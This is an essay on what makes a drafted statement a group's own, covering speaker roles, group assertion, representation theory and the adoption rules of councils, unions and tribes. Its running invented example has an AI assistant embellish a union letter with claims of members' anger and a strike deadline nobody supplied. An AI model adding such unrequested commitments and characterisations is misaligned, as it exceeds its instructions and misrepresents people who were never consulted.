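# Whose voice is it when an AI drafts text for a group?

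## What makes a statement a group's own?

Groups usually speak in words that one or two people wrote. When a union answers a pay offer, a council passes a resolution, a tribe objects to a mine, or a congregation writes to a bereaved family, the text uses "we" even though most of the group didn't help write it. People now ask AI assistants built on language models to write such texts. The assistant takes instructions from one person but writes on behalf of the whole group. The question of how one person's words can count as a group's is much older than AI, and sociologists and philosophers of language have given fairly exact answers to it.

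In an invented example, a trade union branch has a committee of nine, including the branch secretary. The employer offers a pay rise of 3 per cent, and the secretary asks an AI assistant to draft the committee's response, giving the figure and saying it is too low. The assistant produces a page that begins "The branch committee has considered the offer and rejects it", includes the line "our members are angry", and ends with a promise to ballot for strike action unless the employer improves the offer by the end of the month. The committee has not met, and the other eight members do not know the text exists.

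### Who is speaking

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) thought the everyday notion of a "speaker" too crude and split it into three roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed by them. In ordinary conversation, one person fills all three roles. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only the animator. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech, the interpreter is the animator, the speechwriter who composed the original is its author, and the politician is the principal. Goffman added that a principal always acts in a particular capacity, often as part of a "we", and that the same person can switch capacities within minutes, which committees call changing hats.

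Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, applies the scheme to groups. The spokesperson is the animator and may also be the author, while the group is always the principal. "Principal" is ambiguous here, because AI developers use it for the people whose instructions a model follows. In the branch, that would be the secretary, so "group" is the safer term for the party whose position the words express.

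The secretary is the requester, the person who gives the assistant its task, a role missing from Goffman's scheme. The assistant is the drafter, but it is only partly the author in Goffman's sense, because an author picks the sentiments as well as the words. The secretary supplied one sentiment, that the offer is too low, and the assistant supplied the anger, the ballot and the deadline. The spokesperson is whoever has authority to issue words that count as the committee's, which may be the chair, the secretary, or nobody until the next meeting. The group is also a little unclear, since the draft shifts from a committee of nine to "our members", who may number hundreds.

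### Ludwig: authorised words commit the group

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains the spokesperson's role as one that works only because people jointly treat it as working. The rules of chess, for example, define how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so two players can use a bottle cap if they both treat it as the rook. The spokesperson's role is similar, except that the person filling it has to exercise judgement. What the spokesperson says in that role counts as an act of the group. Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, sets out the mechanism in detail, and for the branch it would work roughly as follows.

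1. The committee gives someone the job of speaking for it, through whatever procedure it uses for such decisions. Members who voted for another candidate took part in the procedure and accept its result.
2. The committee settles a message, or gives directions from which the spokesperson can work.
3. The employer and the local press know that unions speak in this way, and know who has the job.
4. The spokesperson speaks or signs in that role and not as a private person.
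5. The utterance then counts as the committee's announcement, and commits the committee to act in accordance with it.

The same account covers press releases, web pages and notices on a board, where authorised people direct the posting without appearing themselves. Most text that AI drafts for groups will be of this kind.

Ludwig does not believe that a group has a mind over and above its members, so the commitment in the last step must be one that the members can hold jointly. They do this by treating what the group announced as settled when they plan together. A committee that has announced its rejection of 3 per cent, for example, plans its next negotiation on the basis that it has rejected 3 per cent. On this account, a group is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting in line with its statement, whatever each of them believes. Three of the nine members may privately think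 the offer decent, but the rejection is still sincere if all nine will act on it. Votes on linked questions can even leave a group with a sincere official position that no member holds. Ludwig's example of insincerity is the tobacco companies that publicly denied that smoking causes cancer while their own decision-making bodies planned on the belief that it does.

If this is right, the evidence for whether the committee's statement is sincere is what its nine members are prepared to do together. A survey of their opinions would not settle the question, and neither the secretary's request nor the finished page contains any of the evidence needed.

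Spokespeople rarely recite a fixed text. Often the group explains its views and leaves the wording to them. Ludwig compares such a spokesperson to a ghostwriter, who interprets someone to an audience, often better than that person could. Only the gist of the statement is then the group's own, since the spokesperson chose the phrasing. When Marie Harf of the US State Department answered a question about the Islamic State with "I think there's a few stages here", the administration counted as asserting that it had a plan in stages, but not as asserting anything about what Harf thought. A group can disown anything that goes beyond its instructions or is more detailed than it had in mind. It can also endorse such additions afterwards, although this does not mean it intended them all along. If the group knows what someone said on its behalf and has had the chance to object, its silence will often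 be taken as endorsement.

The comparison makes the assistant seem somewhat better informed than it is. Ludwig's ghostwriter has been briefed, and a union press officer has usually sat through the meeting. If the committee had met and told the secretary to reject the offer firmly, the rejection would be the committee's. The anger might count as a way of expressing it, but the strike deadline would go well beyond the instructions. In the actual case the committee gave no instructions, so not even the gist of the statement is its own. A reader can't tell from the text which parts came from a briefing and which the drafter invented.

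### Lackey: the group itself asserts

Ludwig treats a group's assertion as something its members bring about together, by analogy with what one person does in speaking. Jennifer Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, argues that the group itself asserts, and may do so when no individual member does. Her main reason is that the standards for assertion apply to the group. A spokesperson can do the job well without believing the message, but the company or commission needs evidence for it. Townsend, in *Group assertion and group silencing*, adds that only the one who made an assertion can retract it. A new press officer can retract what a predecessor announced, which suggests that the assertion belonged to the group from the start.

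Lackey distinguishes two ways a group can assert something. In the first, all the members coordinate, like castaways who together spell out "We Need Help" in the sand, or a research team that composes a single sentence in a shared document. In the second, which is far more common, a spokesperson speaks for the group. The group asserts something when the spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it by an act of communication, has the authority to convey information in that domain, and acts in virtue of that authority. The branch chair might have the authority to speak for the group about pay but not about the employer's plans for a new site.

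Lackey disagrees with Ludwig most sharply over acceptance. She imagines a police chief, with sole power to appoint a spokesperson, who gives the job to a woman named Jane. The town is so sexist that nobody will listen to her, and her fellow officers also reject the appointment. Lackey holds that Jane still speaks for the department because she has the authority, and that an account which depends on the audience's or the members' acceptance would let prejudice strip people of the role. Ludwig replies that a police department is part of a wider legal system, and that acceptance in this wider community sustains the appointment whatever one town thinks of it. On his view, if everyone in a self-contained village, including the chief, accepted somebody else as spokesperson, Jane would hold the role by rule only. For a union with a rule book, the two accounts will nearly always lead to the same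 answer.

Loose groups are harder, and Lackey's treatment of them has consequences for formal ones. She allows many sources of authority, including votes, tradition, and even seizure or coercion. In one of her cases, a crowd gathers outside a dean's office to protest against a dismissal. On the first day, a protester named Mary tells reporters "We object", but this is only her view of what the others think. As the protest continues, Mary keeps reporting the crowd's views, nobody objects, and at some point she acquires the authority to speak for it. Similarly, a branch secretary who has issued statements for years without complaint may be able to commit the committee without a vote. Whether the secretary ought to have that authority is a separate question.

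Marsili has found a real fault in Lackey's definition, which counts anything the spokesperson reasonably intends to convey as asserted, even if it is never stated. In his example, an e-cigarette company knows that its device's battery can explode. Its advertisements truthfully state that the smoke is safe, and the board means customers to conclude that the device is safe. Under Lackey's definition, the company has asserted that the device is safe and so has lied, but it has actually misled people without asserting the falsehood. Marsili would fix this by requiring the spokesperson to put the content into words, present it as true, and commit the group to it, with the authority to do so. This commitment means that the group must give reasons if someone challenges the claim and is open to sanction, such as loss of reputation, if the claim is false.

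The repair seems right as a definition of assertion, but it would be a poor guide to checking drafts because fluent official prose implies so much. "The branch committee has considered the offer" suggests a meeting without mentioning one. On Marsili's account, a committee that issued this sentence without meeting would not have asserted that it met, but the employer would still believe that it had.

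### Pettit: the voice makes the mind

In *Five elements of group agency*, Philip Pettit (2023) denies that the position of a group that acts as an agent exists before it is announced. He means groups organised to pursue goals across changing circumstances. Strangers on a beach who form a chain to save a drowning child act together, but there is no fact about what that group would do on a crumbling cliff. A church or a union, however, has settled ways of working out what to do next. For that it needs a source of direction that its members will follow when they act in its name. Pettit, borrowing from Thomas Hobbes, calls this source a voice.

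The simplest voice for a group is a single spokesperson whose word the members have agreed to go along with. When the spokesperson declares that the group rejects an offer, the declaration is reliable because it makes rejection the group's attitude, not because it reports an attitude the group already had. According to Pettit, this works because members who accept the spokesperson intend to follow the spokesperson's word when they act for the group, so after the declaration they act as members of a group that rejects the offer. Most groups instead construct a voice through votes, discussion and correction. Since plain majority voting can produce contradictory positions, that voice cannot simply mirror the members' opinions issue by issue.

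A group therefore has fewer excuses than a person for acting against an attitude it has stated. Someone who reports "I believe the plan will work" and then acts otherwise can say that they misread their own mind or later changed it. In Pettit's terms, a person who avows an attitude gives up the first excuse, and a person who pledges it gives up both. What an authorised voice ascribes to the group is always at least an avowal, because it isn't based on evidence about the group's mind and so can't be a misreading of that evidence. A group can also pledge its intentions, but not its beliefs or desires.

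This makes drafting much more consequential, because on Pettit's view the committee may have no complete position against which the nine members can check a draft for accuracy. Before the meeting, the committee has no position on a strike ballot or on the end of the month. If the nine are tired and approve a well-written draft at the end of a long agenda, the committee then has a position on both, even though the drafter picked the date. The members can change their minds later, but they can't claim that the statement misreported them.

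Pettit grants that a group also acts on attitudes its voice has never spelled out, including what plainly follows from positions it has already taken. A drafter who has last year's resolutions can therefore test a new text against them. The voice's creative power is also limited to the group's own attitudes. A vote can make it true that the committee rejects the offer, but not that the members are angry or that the committee had considered the offer before the vote. That last statement is a claim of mandate, meaning wording that states or implies that the group decided, agreed or authorised something, and its truth depends on the record of what people did.

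### A draft that nobody has adopted

Drafting, issuing and adopting a statement are separate acts. Drafting means composing the words, and issuing means presenting them to an audience in the group's name. A group adopts a draft when it makes the draft its own, for instance by a vote or an authorised signature. A mandate is authority the group gives, under its own rules, for something to be issued in its name. The group can give it before or after the drafting.

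While the page is still on the secretary's screen, all three philosophers would say that it is not yet the committee's statement. For Ludwig, nobody has spoken in the role of spokesperson, so the text does not commit the committee. For Lackey, no one with authority has communicated anything. For Pettit, the rejection it describes does not exist yet, and the page is a proposal about what the committee's attitude might become. In *Authority and group assertion*, Garibay Garcia (2025) rejects the division into coordinated and spokesperson cases and argues that every group assertion is marked by the exercise of authority to assert on the group's behalf. Garibay Garcia would therefore have to agree with the other three about the page.

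The accounts begin to differ if the secretary sends the page to the employer on Wednesday, a day before the committee meets. Suppose first that neither rule nor custom allows this. The statement is the secretary's own, even if it is on the committee's letterhead, and the committee can repudiate it. If the committee finds out and keeps quiet, Ludwig would tend to treat the silence as endorsement of this statement. On Lackey's account, repeated silence gradually gives the secretary authority to make later statements. Pettit's account requires the members to go along with the secretary as their voice, and on Wednesday they have not done so.

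Now suppose that custom does let the secretary speak on pay. On Lackey's view, the committee has asserted its rejection, even though eight of its nine members have not read it. On Pettit's view, if the custom amounts to accepting the secretary's word as the committee's on such matters, sending the email created both the rejection and the strike deadline. Ludwig would ask whether the secretary may make policy or only announce it. A spokesperson who may make policy can commit a group to things it never intended. But if the secretary may only announce policy, there was no decision to announce, and the committee can disown both the rejection and the deadline on Thursday. The assistant's draft is identical in all these cases, and the secretary's request doesn't indicate which one applies.

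## What gives someone the right to speak for others?

A secretary's email commits a committee only if the secretary had authority to send it. Political theorists disagree about where such authority comes from, and some argue that a person can become a group's representative without it.

### Hobbes: owning the words

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), took his terms from the theatre. He called the person who speaks the words the actor, and the person who owns them the author. Unlike Goffman's author, who chooses the words, Hobbes's author is responsible for them even without having written any. Hobbes defined authority as the right to do something, which an actor has only by commission or licence from the author.

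When an actor makes an agreement with an author's authority, it binds the author as if the author had made it in person, but only within the limits of the commission. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing those limits does so at their own risk. If the actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone, because there is no other author. A promise of a strike ballot that went beyond the committee's instructions would therefore bind only the secretary. In the actual case, the secretary had no commission at all and so is responsible for the whole page.

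Hobbes also explains how many people can have one voice. A crowd becomes a single person when one representative, either an individual or an assembly, acts for it with the consent of every member. The unity is in the representative, since the members remain many. Each member owns what the representative does within the limits they set. When the representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as everyone's, because opposing votes cancel out and the majority's remaining votes are unopposed. A committee member who votes on Thursday to accept 3 per cent therefore owns the committee's decision to reject it, along with the other eight members.

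### Pitkin: four views of representation

Hobbes settles who answers for a statement, but a properly authorised spokesperson can still do the job badly. In *The Concept of Representation*, Hanna Pitkin (1967) took authorisation to be one of several things people mean by "represent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out her four views, and each raises a different question about the branch secretary.

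- **Formalistic representation** concerns the arrangements around the role. Authorisation is the way a representative gets the position, and accountability is the members' power to punish the representative or get a response. These tell us whether the secretary holds the post legitimately and can lose it, but not whether the secretary's statements are any good.
- **Symbolic representation** depends on what the representative means to the members. A secretary of twenty years' standing may embody the branch for them, and the test is whether they accept this.
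- **Descriptive representation** is resemblance. A secretary who works the same shifts for the same pay as the members represents them in this sense.
- **Substantive representation** is acting for the members' benefit. Pitkin thought this the best account, provided that the representative also stays responsive to them.

The views can conflict. Members may elect a secretary from head office who resembles none of them and gets them 5 per cent.

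The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes two senses of accountability, explaining one's actions and facing a sanction for them. On Thursday the committee could make the secretary explain the strike deadline, and at the next election the members could choose somebody else. Mansbridge thinks theorists rely too much on sanctions, which often fail. Where members have picked someone who already shares their aims, she expects accountability to consist mostly of explanation, ideally with each side questioning the other.

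Even a well-chosen representative has to decide whether to follow the members' wishes or their interests. A delegate does what the members want, while a trustee uses their own judgement. The secretary, acting as a delegate, would wait until Thursday and send what the committee decided, but as a trustee might add a deadline because it would strengthen the union's position. Edmund Burke made the best-known case for the trustee when he told the voters of Bristol that the man they chose was a member of Parliament and not of Bristol. According to Pitkin, Burke thought of interests as objective facts, which would explain why he trusted a representative to find them without asking the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pitkin advised against resolving the conflict and wanted citizens to protect the autonomy of both the representative and the people represented. *From Delegates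 to Trustees* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models that stand in for voters.

### Saward: representation as a claim

Michael Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, rejects the choice between delegate and trustee because both roles assume that the members have interests which anyone can look up. In his view, a representative has to interpret those interests, and in doing so portrays the members in one of several possible ways. He therefore studies claims to represent rather than representation as an accomplished fact. In a representative claim, a maker puts forward a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent, and offers the claim to an audience.

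| Part of the claim | What it is | In the branch statement |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever constructs the claim | The secretary, with the assistant as drafter |
| Subject | Whoever the claim offers as representative | The branch committee |
| Object | The represented, as the claim portrays them | An angry membership that is ready to vote on a strike |
| Referent | The actual people | Several hundred members with various opinions |
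| Audience | Those who receive the claim | The employer, the local press and the members themselves |

The object is a portrayal of the referent, as a Rembrandt self-portrait is a portrayal of Rembrandt. The statement gives the employer only a portrayal of the members, and the employer has to guess how closely it resembles them.

Saward counts scriptwriters and spin doctors among those who create such portraits, so a drafter can be a maker without holding any position in the group. "Angry" is one of his examples of the adjectives that politicians attach to constituencies, and here the assistant turned the secretary's one complaint into a description of several hundred people. Saward adds that claims succeed only if they use ideas the audience already recognises. Angry members and end-of-month deadlines are stock features of union letters, which is probably why the assistant used them, and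 also why the employer would find them believable.

Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, argues that Saward treats two relations as one. A lawyer represents a client before the court, which involves two parties. In the closing speech the lawyer also represents the client *as* an innocent bystander, which adds a third element that Fossen calls the characterisation. This distinction makes the assistant's part much clearer, because its draft represents the members as angry even though the assistant doesn't represent them. A newspaper could also represent them as angry, but the assistant's draft goes out under the committee's name, so it looks like the members' own account of themselves.

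People can object to a claim made on their behalf. Saward calls this "reading back", as in "who are you to tell me what I want?" In the 2005 British general election, Michael Howard's Conservatives portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and many voters did not accept the description. Claims can also silence people. They can make it seem unnecessary for the people represented to be present, or replace their voice even while giving them one, and they favour those with the means to make claims. Saward does not think silencing is inevitable, since a claim also gives people an identity from which they can dissent. But members can only dissent from a claim they know about, so they can write in to disagree if they read "our members are angry" in the local paper, but not if it is in an email to their employer that they never see.

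Saward offers his scheme as an aid to analysis, not a standard of conduct. We can use it to explain how the secretary's statement works and why its success depends on the response, but not to judge whether the secretary had any right to make it.

### Salkin: the audience can create a representative

Wendy Salkin (2021) argues in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* that a person can become a representative without anyone in the group making the claim that Saward requires. An informal political representative speaks or acts for others without having been selected through a systematic procedure, such as an election. They get the role when an audience sincerely takes them to be speaking for the group. For example, in December 1955, during the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, the mayor asked a delegation of Black residents who their spokesman was. Everyone looked at Martin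 Luther King, and the mayor told him to come forward.

Salkin lists four signs that an audience has made someone a group's representative. The audience attributes the person's words to the group, treats the person as a credible source about the group, relies on the person to learn what members want, or invites the person to stand in for them. The status holds only for that audience and in that setting. It can also rest on a mistake. In one example, fourteen white students turn to Ambor, the one Black student in their seminar, to hear what growing up Black in America is like, even though they know she grew up in Jamaica. Salkin thinks they have still made her a representative of Black American students, because what she tells them will shape how they see those students.

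Ambor has been conscripted, Salkin's term for becoming a representative unwillingly or unknowingly. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom critics treated as the voice of Black America, said, "I didn't ask for a crown." Salkin argues that the first duty falls on audiences, who should ask whether the person knows enough, is willing, and has the group's support. Conscripts with significant influence may have to speak for the group or publicly disown the role. They can refuse to do either if the role is demeaning or too burdensome, unless the group's need is urgent and outweighs their objection.

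Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, argue that speaking for a group requires authority from the group, the speaker's intention to speak for it, and recognition by the audience. If recognition were enough, they object, audiences would have far too much power, and officials could get a community's consent by picking members who would give it. In Uganda, organisations consulting communities about a forest programme sorted the population into farmers, bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited "representatives" whom nobody had appointed. In Australia, an Aboriginal civil servant, called Jay in the paper, kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves. They still took his opinions as the Aboriginal view, and eventually he met such questions with a blank face. Jay had only the audience's recognition, so on this account the community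 had not spoken.

Salkin replies to this sort of objection that her theory only describes the power audiences already have. That seems right about influence, and her account of authorisation removes much of the remaining disagreement. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), she explains that a group's authorisation gives its representative more discretion over what to speak about and how. Only an authorised representative can make concessions on the group's behalf, and one who makes a commitment for the group may sometimes criticise members who fail to honour it. So on her view too, the Ugandan charcoal dealers could not have conceded anything for their communities. The theories still differ over whether anyone represented those communities, but under both, the communities were not bound.

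If the employer believes the Wednesday email, the secretary has influenced what the employer thinks of several hundred people, whatever the rule book says. But that influence does not give the secretary the power to settle for 4 per cent.

### What a representative without a mandate owes the group

In Salkin's theory, influence brings duties even when nobody authorised it. She argues that people who speak for oppressed or marginalised groups should consult those they represent, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, asks only for best efforts at consultation, since nobody can poll a majority of a group whose size is unknown. King and his colleagues could not talk to about 40,000 Black bus riders one by one, so they consulted ministers, teachers, union leaders and others who knew different parts of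 the community. Transparency means telling people what the representative is doing and why, beforehand if possible, because otherwise they may never learn that there was something to object to.

Ludwig is willing to treat a group's informed silence as endorsement. Salkin is more cautious when the group is oppressed, because oppression can keep people quiet.

Salkin sorts the complaints that members can make into three families.

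- **Content complaints** cover bad consequences, misdescription and what Salkin calls expressive wrongs. A union member who is quite happy with 3 per cent could complain that "our members are angry" misdescribes them.
- **Procedural complaints** include failure to consult, partiality, use of the wrong channels, breach of confidence and failure to heed a call. The other eight committee members could complain that nobody consulted them.
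- **Power complaints** concern what the representative's position does to the members' own chances of being heard. They include occlusion, where the speaker gets the attention instead of the group, as well as displacement, missed opportunities and concessions.

A union branch is far more formal than the groups Salkin has in mind, but her list still helps find faults in the draft. The anger and the lack of consultation are separate faults. Removing the anger would address the contented member's objection, but the committee would still object that it wasn't consulted.

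### Could the assistant be the representative?

Hobbes's definition of an actor would allow the committee to resolve to own whatever the assistant writes about pay, and those statements would then bind the committee. But if a draft goes beyond the commission, Hobbes transfers the obligation to the actor, and an assistant cannot hold a ballot or pay for a broken agreement. Someone else has to answer for the words, most obviously the secretary who sent them. It is simpler to say that the secretary was the actor from the start and the assistant helped write the text.

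The assistant also fits most of Pitkin's views of representation poorly. It has no post to gain or lose, and it shares neither the members' work nor their pay. It can give reasons for the deadline if asked, but it attended no discussion from which it could report them. It comes closest on the substantive view, since a good draft might well serve the members' interests. But Pitkin also requires responsiveness to the people represented, and the assistant has heard from only one of them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses a proposal by some researchers to train models as proxies that predict an individual citizen's preferences. Those models would at least start from information about the person they stand for.

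In Saward's terms, the assistant is one of the makers of the claim, and the committee is its subject. The employer is told that the committee speaks for the members, and the assistant is not part of that claim. The assistant also fails Townsend and Lupin's test, because the group has not authorised it and the employer does not recognise it as a spokesperson. Without those two conditions, it hardly matters whether software can meet the third, which is intending to speak for the group.

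Under Salkin's theory, the answer depends on how people treat the assistant's words. When the secretary uses the assistant to write a letter, the employer attributes the words to the committee, so any influence belongs to the secretary and the committee. But suppose a reporter asks an assistant what the branch's members think of the offer, and prints the answer as their view. Treating the assistant as a credible source and relying on it to learn what the members want are two of Salkin's signs. She defines representatives as individuals or groups, so the assistant might not qualify, but the members would face the same problem either way. An assistant asked for the Aboriginal view would probably write one, whereas Jay could keep a blank face.

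When an AI assistant drafts text on request, it helps someone else make a representative claim. Its role is still substantial, because it can decide how the claim portrays people it has never heard from.

### Groups that cannot give a mandate

Requiring a mandate to speak for others would protect groups from bad spokespeople, but it would leave some groups with no spokesperson at all. Formal authorisation needs a list of members, a procedure and usually a safe place to meet. Survivors of sexual assault have no such list, and undocumented migrants may put themselves in danger by appearing on one. Elected politicians often avoid unpopular groups because they fear losing votes. Salkin argues that informal representatives can voice interests that official bodies ignore, and can help people recognise their common interests, as labour organisers long have. Rigoberta Menchú, who speaks both Spanish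 and K'iche', could carry messages between Indigenous Guatemalans and their government.

A group that cannot appoint a spokesperson usually cannot dismiss one either. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that the wisest Black Americans thought agitation for social equality was folly, and he pledged his race's patient help to white Southerners. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced him as a representative of Black people. W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white Americans could now reply that if this was all Black people asked, they could have it. Black Americans who wanted more had to argue against their supposed spokesman.

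Salkin therefore permits the practice only under constraints. Representatives must use their position against the group's oppression, and they must treat its members as equals. When these duties conflict, treating members as equals normally takes priority. She imagines that King, in private talks with the city, is offered a good settlement that will be withdrawn if he consults the riders. She presumes that he should consult them anyway. That presumption is weaker if the group has already authorised him or has other ways of being heard, and perhaps in rare cases of desperate need.

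King had much informal authorisation by then. Community leaders had agreed to the boycott at a quarrelsome meeting, though only about 20 stayed to the end, and volunteers had delivered leaflets door to door. The organisers hoped that 60 per cent of riders would take part, and on the first morning almost all did.

The branch secretary can't use this argument, because the committee can give a mandate on Thursday. Salkin herself thinks that workers who are organising should elect people to roles such as dealing with the boss, where this is feasible and would help them. The argument has more force for someone who asks an assistant to write on behalf of tenants with no association, or a community that the authorities refuse to recognise. In those cases, the assistant could give a capable advocate the kind of official prose that better-funded groups pay for.

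However, Salkin sees a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for a people without deferring to it when oppressors justified their rule by saying that people could not govern itself. An outsider can overcome the presumption only with the group's authorisation and in active conversation with its members. Many Indigenous peoples have this history. An assistant drafting for one of them is not its representative, but any sentiment it adds beyond what the requester supplied comes from a non-member that has not consulted anyone about it.

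## How do councils, unions, tribes and congregations authorise a statement?

Most formal bodies care much less about who writes their statements than about who approves them. In Madison, Wisconsin, anybody may draft a resolution for the city council, so a resident could bring one that an AI assistant wrote. The rules matter once someone wants the draft to count as the council's statement. Salkin calls representation formal when a group chooses its representatives through systematic procedures. Councils, unions, tribes and congregations mostly choose theirs this way, and most also have set procedures for adopting a draft as their position.

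### Councils

The City of Madison's *Legislative Process* describes how its council usually adopts a resolution. A draft needs a sponsor, normally the mayor or an alderperson (council member). The finance department adds a note on the cost, and a committee usually looks at the text. The council introduces the resolution at one meeting and votes at a later one, unless two-thirds of the members agree to act at once. It needs eleven votes to pass, however many members take part, and the mayor can veto it. The clerk then writes up the proceedings and the mayor signs them. Madison does not restrict who drafts a resolution, but only the city attorney may write an ordinance, which is a local law.

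A motion is a proposal that a member puts to a meeting, usually with a second member's support. A resolution is a text that the council adopts by voting for a motion. It can approve a contract, set internal policy or, according to the City of Bellingham's *Guide to City Council Meetings*, simply express the council's opinion. The minutes record what the meeting did. In Bellingham, Washington, committees discuss and recommend, but only the full council can take a formal vote. A committee's support is therefore not enough to authorise a letter that begins "the council believes".

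A council's minutes are good evidence that it adopted a text, but not that its members thought about it. The sample council rules in MRSC's *Mayor & Councilmember Handbook* (2025), a guide for local officials in Washington State, include a consent agenda, which lets a council pass a batch of routine items in one vote, although any member can pull an item out for separate consideration. The rules also count a member who is present but fails to vote without a valid reason as having voted yes. A letter drafted by an AI assistant could therefore become the council's letter even if hardly anyone had read it.

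A mayor's letter differs from a council's resolution, even on the same headed paper. In Washington's mayor-council cities, the council sets policy and the mayor carries it out. MRSC lists the mayor as the city's official spokesman, speaking "in accordance with views or goals set by council". If the council has never voted on a subject, the mayor has no council position to report.

Some cities let the mayor issue statements alone on uncontroversial matters. Under the City of Boulder's *Declarations and Resolutions* (2020), a group with substantial local support can ask the mayor for a declaration on something outside the city's own business. The mayor must first decide that it raises no substantial political issue. The proposal then goes to the committee that sets the council's agenda, and any member who wants the whole council to issue it instead can tell the committee.

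Other members have less freedom. In North Bend, Oregon, the mayor presents the official position to the press, and other members may do so only if a council majority authorises them. A member who writes a letter that departs from the council's position must say so in it and may not use the city's letterhead. In Monroe, also in Oregon, the ordinance *Miscellaneous Provisions* (2010) applies a similar rule to the mayor, who must present the majority position and label any personal opinion as personal.

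People who address a council may have a small incentive to claim that they speak for a group. MRSC's sample rules suggest three minutes for an ordinary speaker at a public hearing and five for someone presenting a group's official position.

### Unions

UNISON's *Rulebook 2025* (2025) makes an annual conference of branch delegates the highest authority in the British public-service union. Between conferences, an elected National Executive Council has full power to act for the union, as long as it stays within the union's stated aims and does not contradict the rules or conference policy. The general secretary can act for the executive between its meetings, but must then seek its endorsement. The executive therefore does not need a ballot to call a pay offer an insult, publish a counter-claim or urge members to vote against the offer.

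Strikes are different because only the executive, or the general secretary on its behalf, can authorise industrial action, and nobody may instruct members to take it until they have had the chance to vote in a ballot. If the invented branch belonged to UNISON, its committee could not authorise a strike even by a unanimous vote. It could ask the national union to act and tell the employer that it had. The assistant's draft, with its end-of-month deadline, contains a threat that the committee has no power to carry out alone.

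Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a British union can be liable for industrial action that one of its committees or officials calls, even if its rules give them no power to do so. To avoid liability, the union's leadership has to repudiate the call in writing as soon as reasonably practicable, and the union has to write to the members concerned. A letter might therefore make the union liable if it tells members to stop work, but not if it only criticises an offer.

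UNISON's *Code of good branch practice 2010* (2010) requires any branch proposal to have the support of a general meeting or the branch committee. It advises officers to agree on a single media contact, normally the branch secretary, who answers to the committee and gives the union's opinions rather than their own. The rulebook makes the secretary responsible for communicating on the branch's behalf with its members and the union's own offices. That list does not include the employer or the press, so a secretary writing to either should be able to point to some other authority, such as a committee decision.

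A small number of people can make such a decision. The University of York UNISON Branch's *York Branch Rules* set the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, at one third of the committee. Three members of the invented committee of nine could therefore hold a valid meeting, and two of them could outvote the third. "The committee has rejected the offer" would then be true, even though six of the nine members were absent.

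Some branches also have a procedure for emergencies. Birkbeck's *Branch rules*, which govern a branch of the University and College Union, allow the president to act for the committee between meetings if the action is urgent and necessary. The president must report it for approval as soon as practicable. The invented secretary would struggle to use a rule like this, because it gives the power to the president and a reply to a pay offer could probably wait from Wednesday to Thursday.

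"Our members" is also less precise than it sounds. In UNISON, retired members can attend branch meetings and vote on many subjects, but not on the pay and conditions of people still in work, so only working members would vote on the 3 per cent offer. Some unions also aim to speak for people who never joined. The *Core rules* of GMB, another British union, include the aim of representing "all workers", which is an ambition and not a legal duty.

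In the United States, a union that wins recognition for a workplace bargains for every employee in the unit, including those who voted against it and those who refuse to join. In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a union breaks its duty of fair representation if it treats any of them arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. The union can therefore negotiate for all of them and must consider their interests, but this doesn't mean they all share its views. A drafter can truthfully write "we bargain for everyone at the plant" because of the union's legal status, but would need a ballot or a survey to write "everyone at the plant rejects this offer".

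UNISON's rule on late motions shows how little paperwork a mandate requires. A branch that wants the national conference to consider a motion that missed the agenda must send it in writing, signed by the branch secretary and chair, and state which meeting debated and adopted it. Naming the meeting would distinguish a real decision of the invented committee from a page on the secretary's screen.

### Tribes

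A tribal council's resolution looks much like a city's, but the council represents a government whose claim to authority is older than the state around it. In the United States, federally recognised tribes deal with federal agencies as governments rather than as interest groups. In Executive Order 13175, signed in 2000, President Clinton directed agencies to consult "tribal officials", defined as elected or duly appointed officials of tribal governments or of organisations that those governments authorise. An agency may learn a great deal from an individual member's letter, but reading it does not count as consulting the tribe.

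The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 encouraged tribes to adopt written constitutions, and required these to give the tribe or its council the power to negotiate with federal, state and local governments. The Oglala Sioux Tribe's 1936 constitution gives this power to its council. Readers can check whether a tribe has taken a position by looking at its council's resolutions. A resolution typically opens by citing the part of the constitution that the council is acting under. It ends with a certificate in which the secretary states how many members the council has, how many attended, and how they voted.

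Several of the Pueblos in New Mexico have no written constitution, and in some of them religious leaders choose the governor. A requester from such a community may have full authority but no document to prove it, so the lack of a document does not show that nobody gave a mandate.

The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports this caution. Article 18 recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to take part in decisions through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Under Articles 19 and 32, states are to consult them through their own representative institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures or approving projects that affect them. The Declaration does not define such consent, but UN bodies have explained it in fairly consistent terms. Consent is free if nobody coerced or manipulated the people giving it, prior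 if they had time to decide in their own way before the state gave its approval, and informed if they knew the project's scale, purpose and likely effects.

Governments and many Indigenous peoples disagree about whether "free, prior and informed consent", as used in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, amounts to a veto. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it read the phrase as calling for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. The text partly supports both readings. Article 10 forbids relocating a people without their consent, but Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent and don't specify what happens if it is refused.

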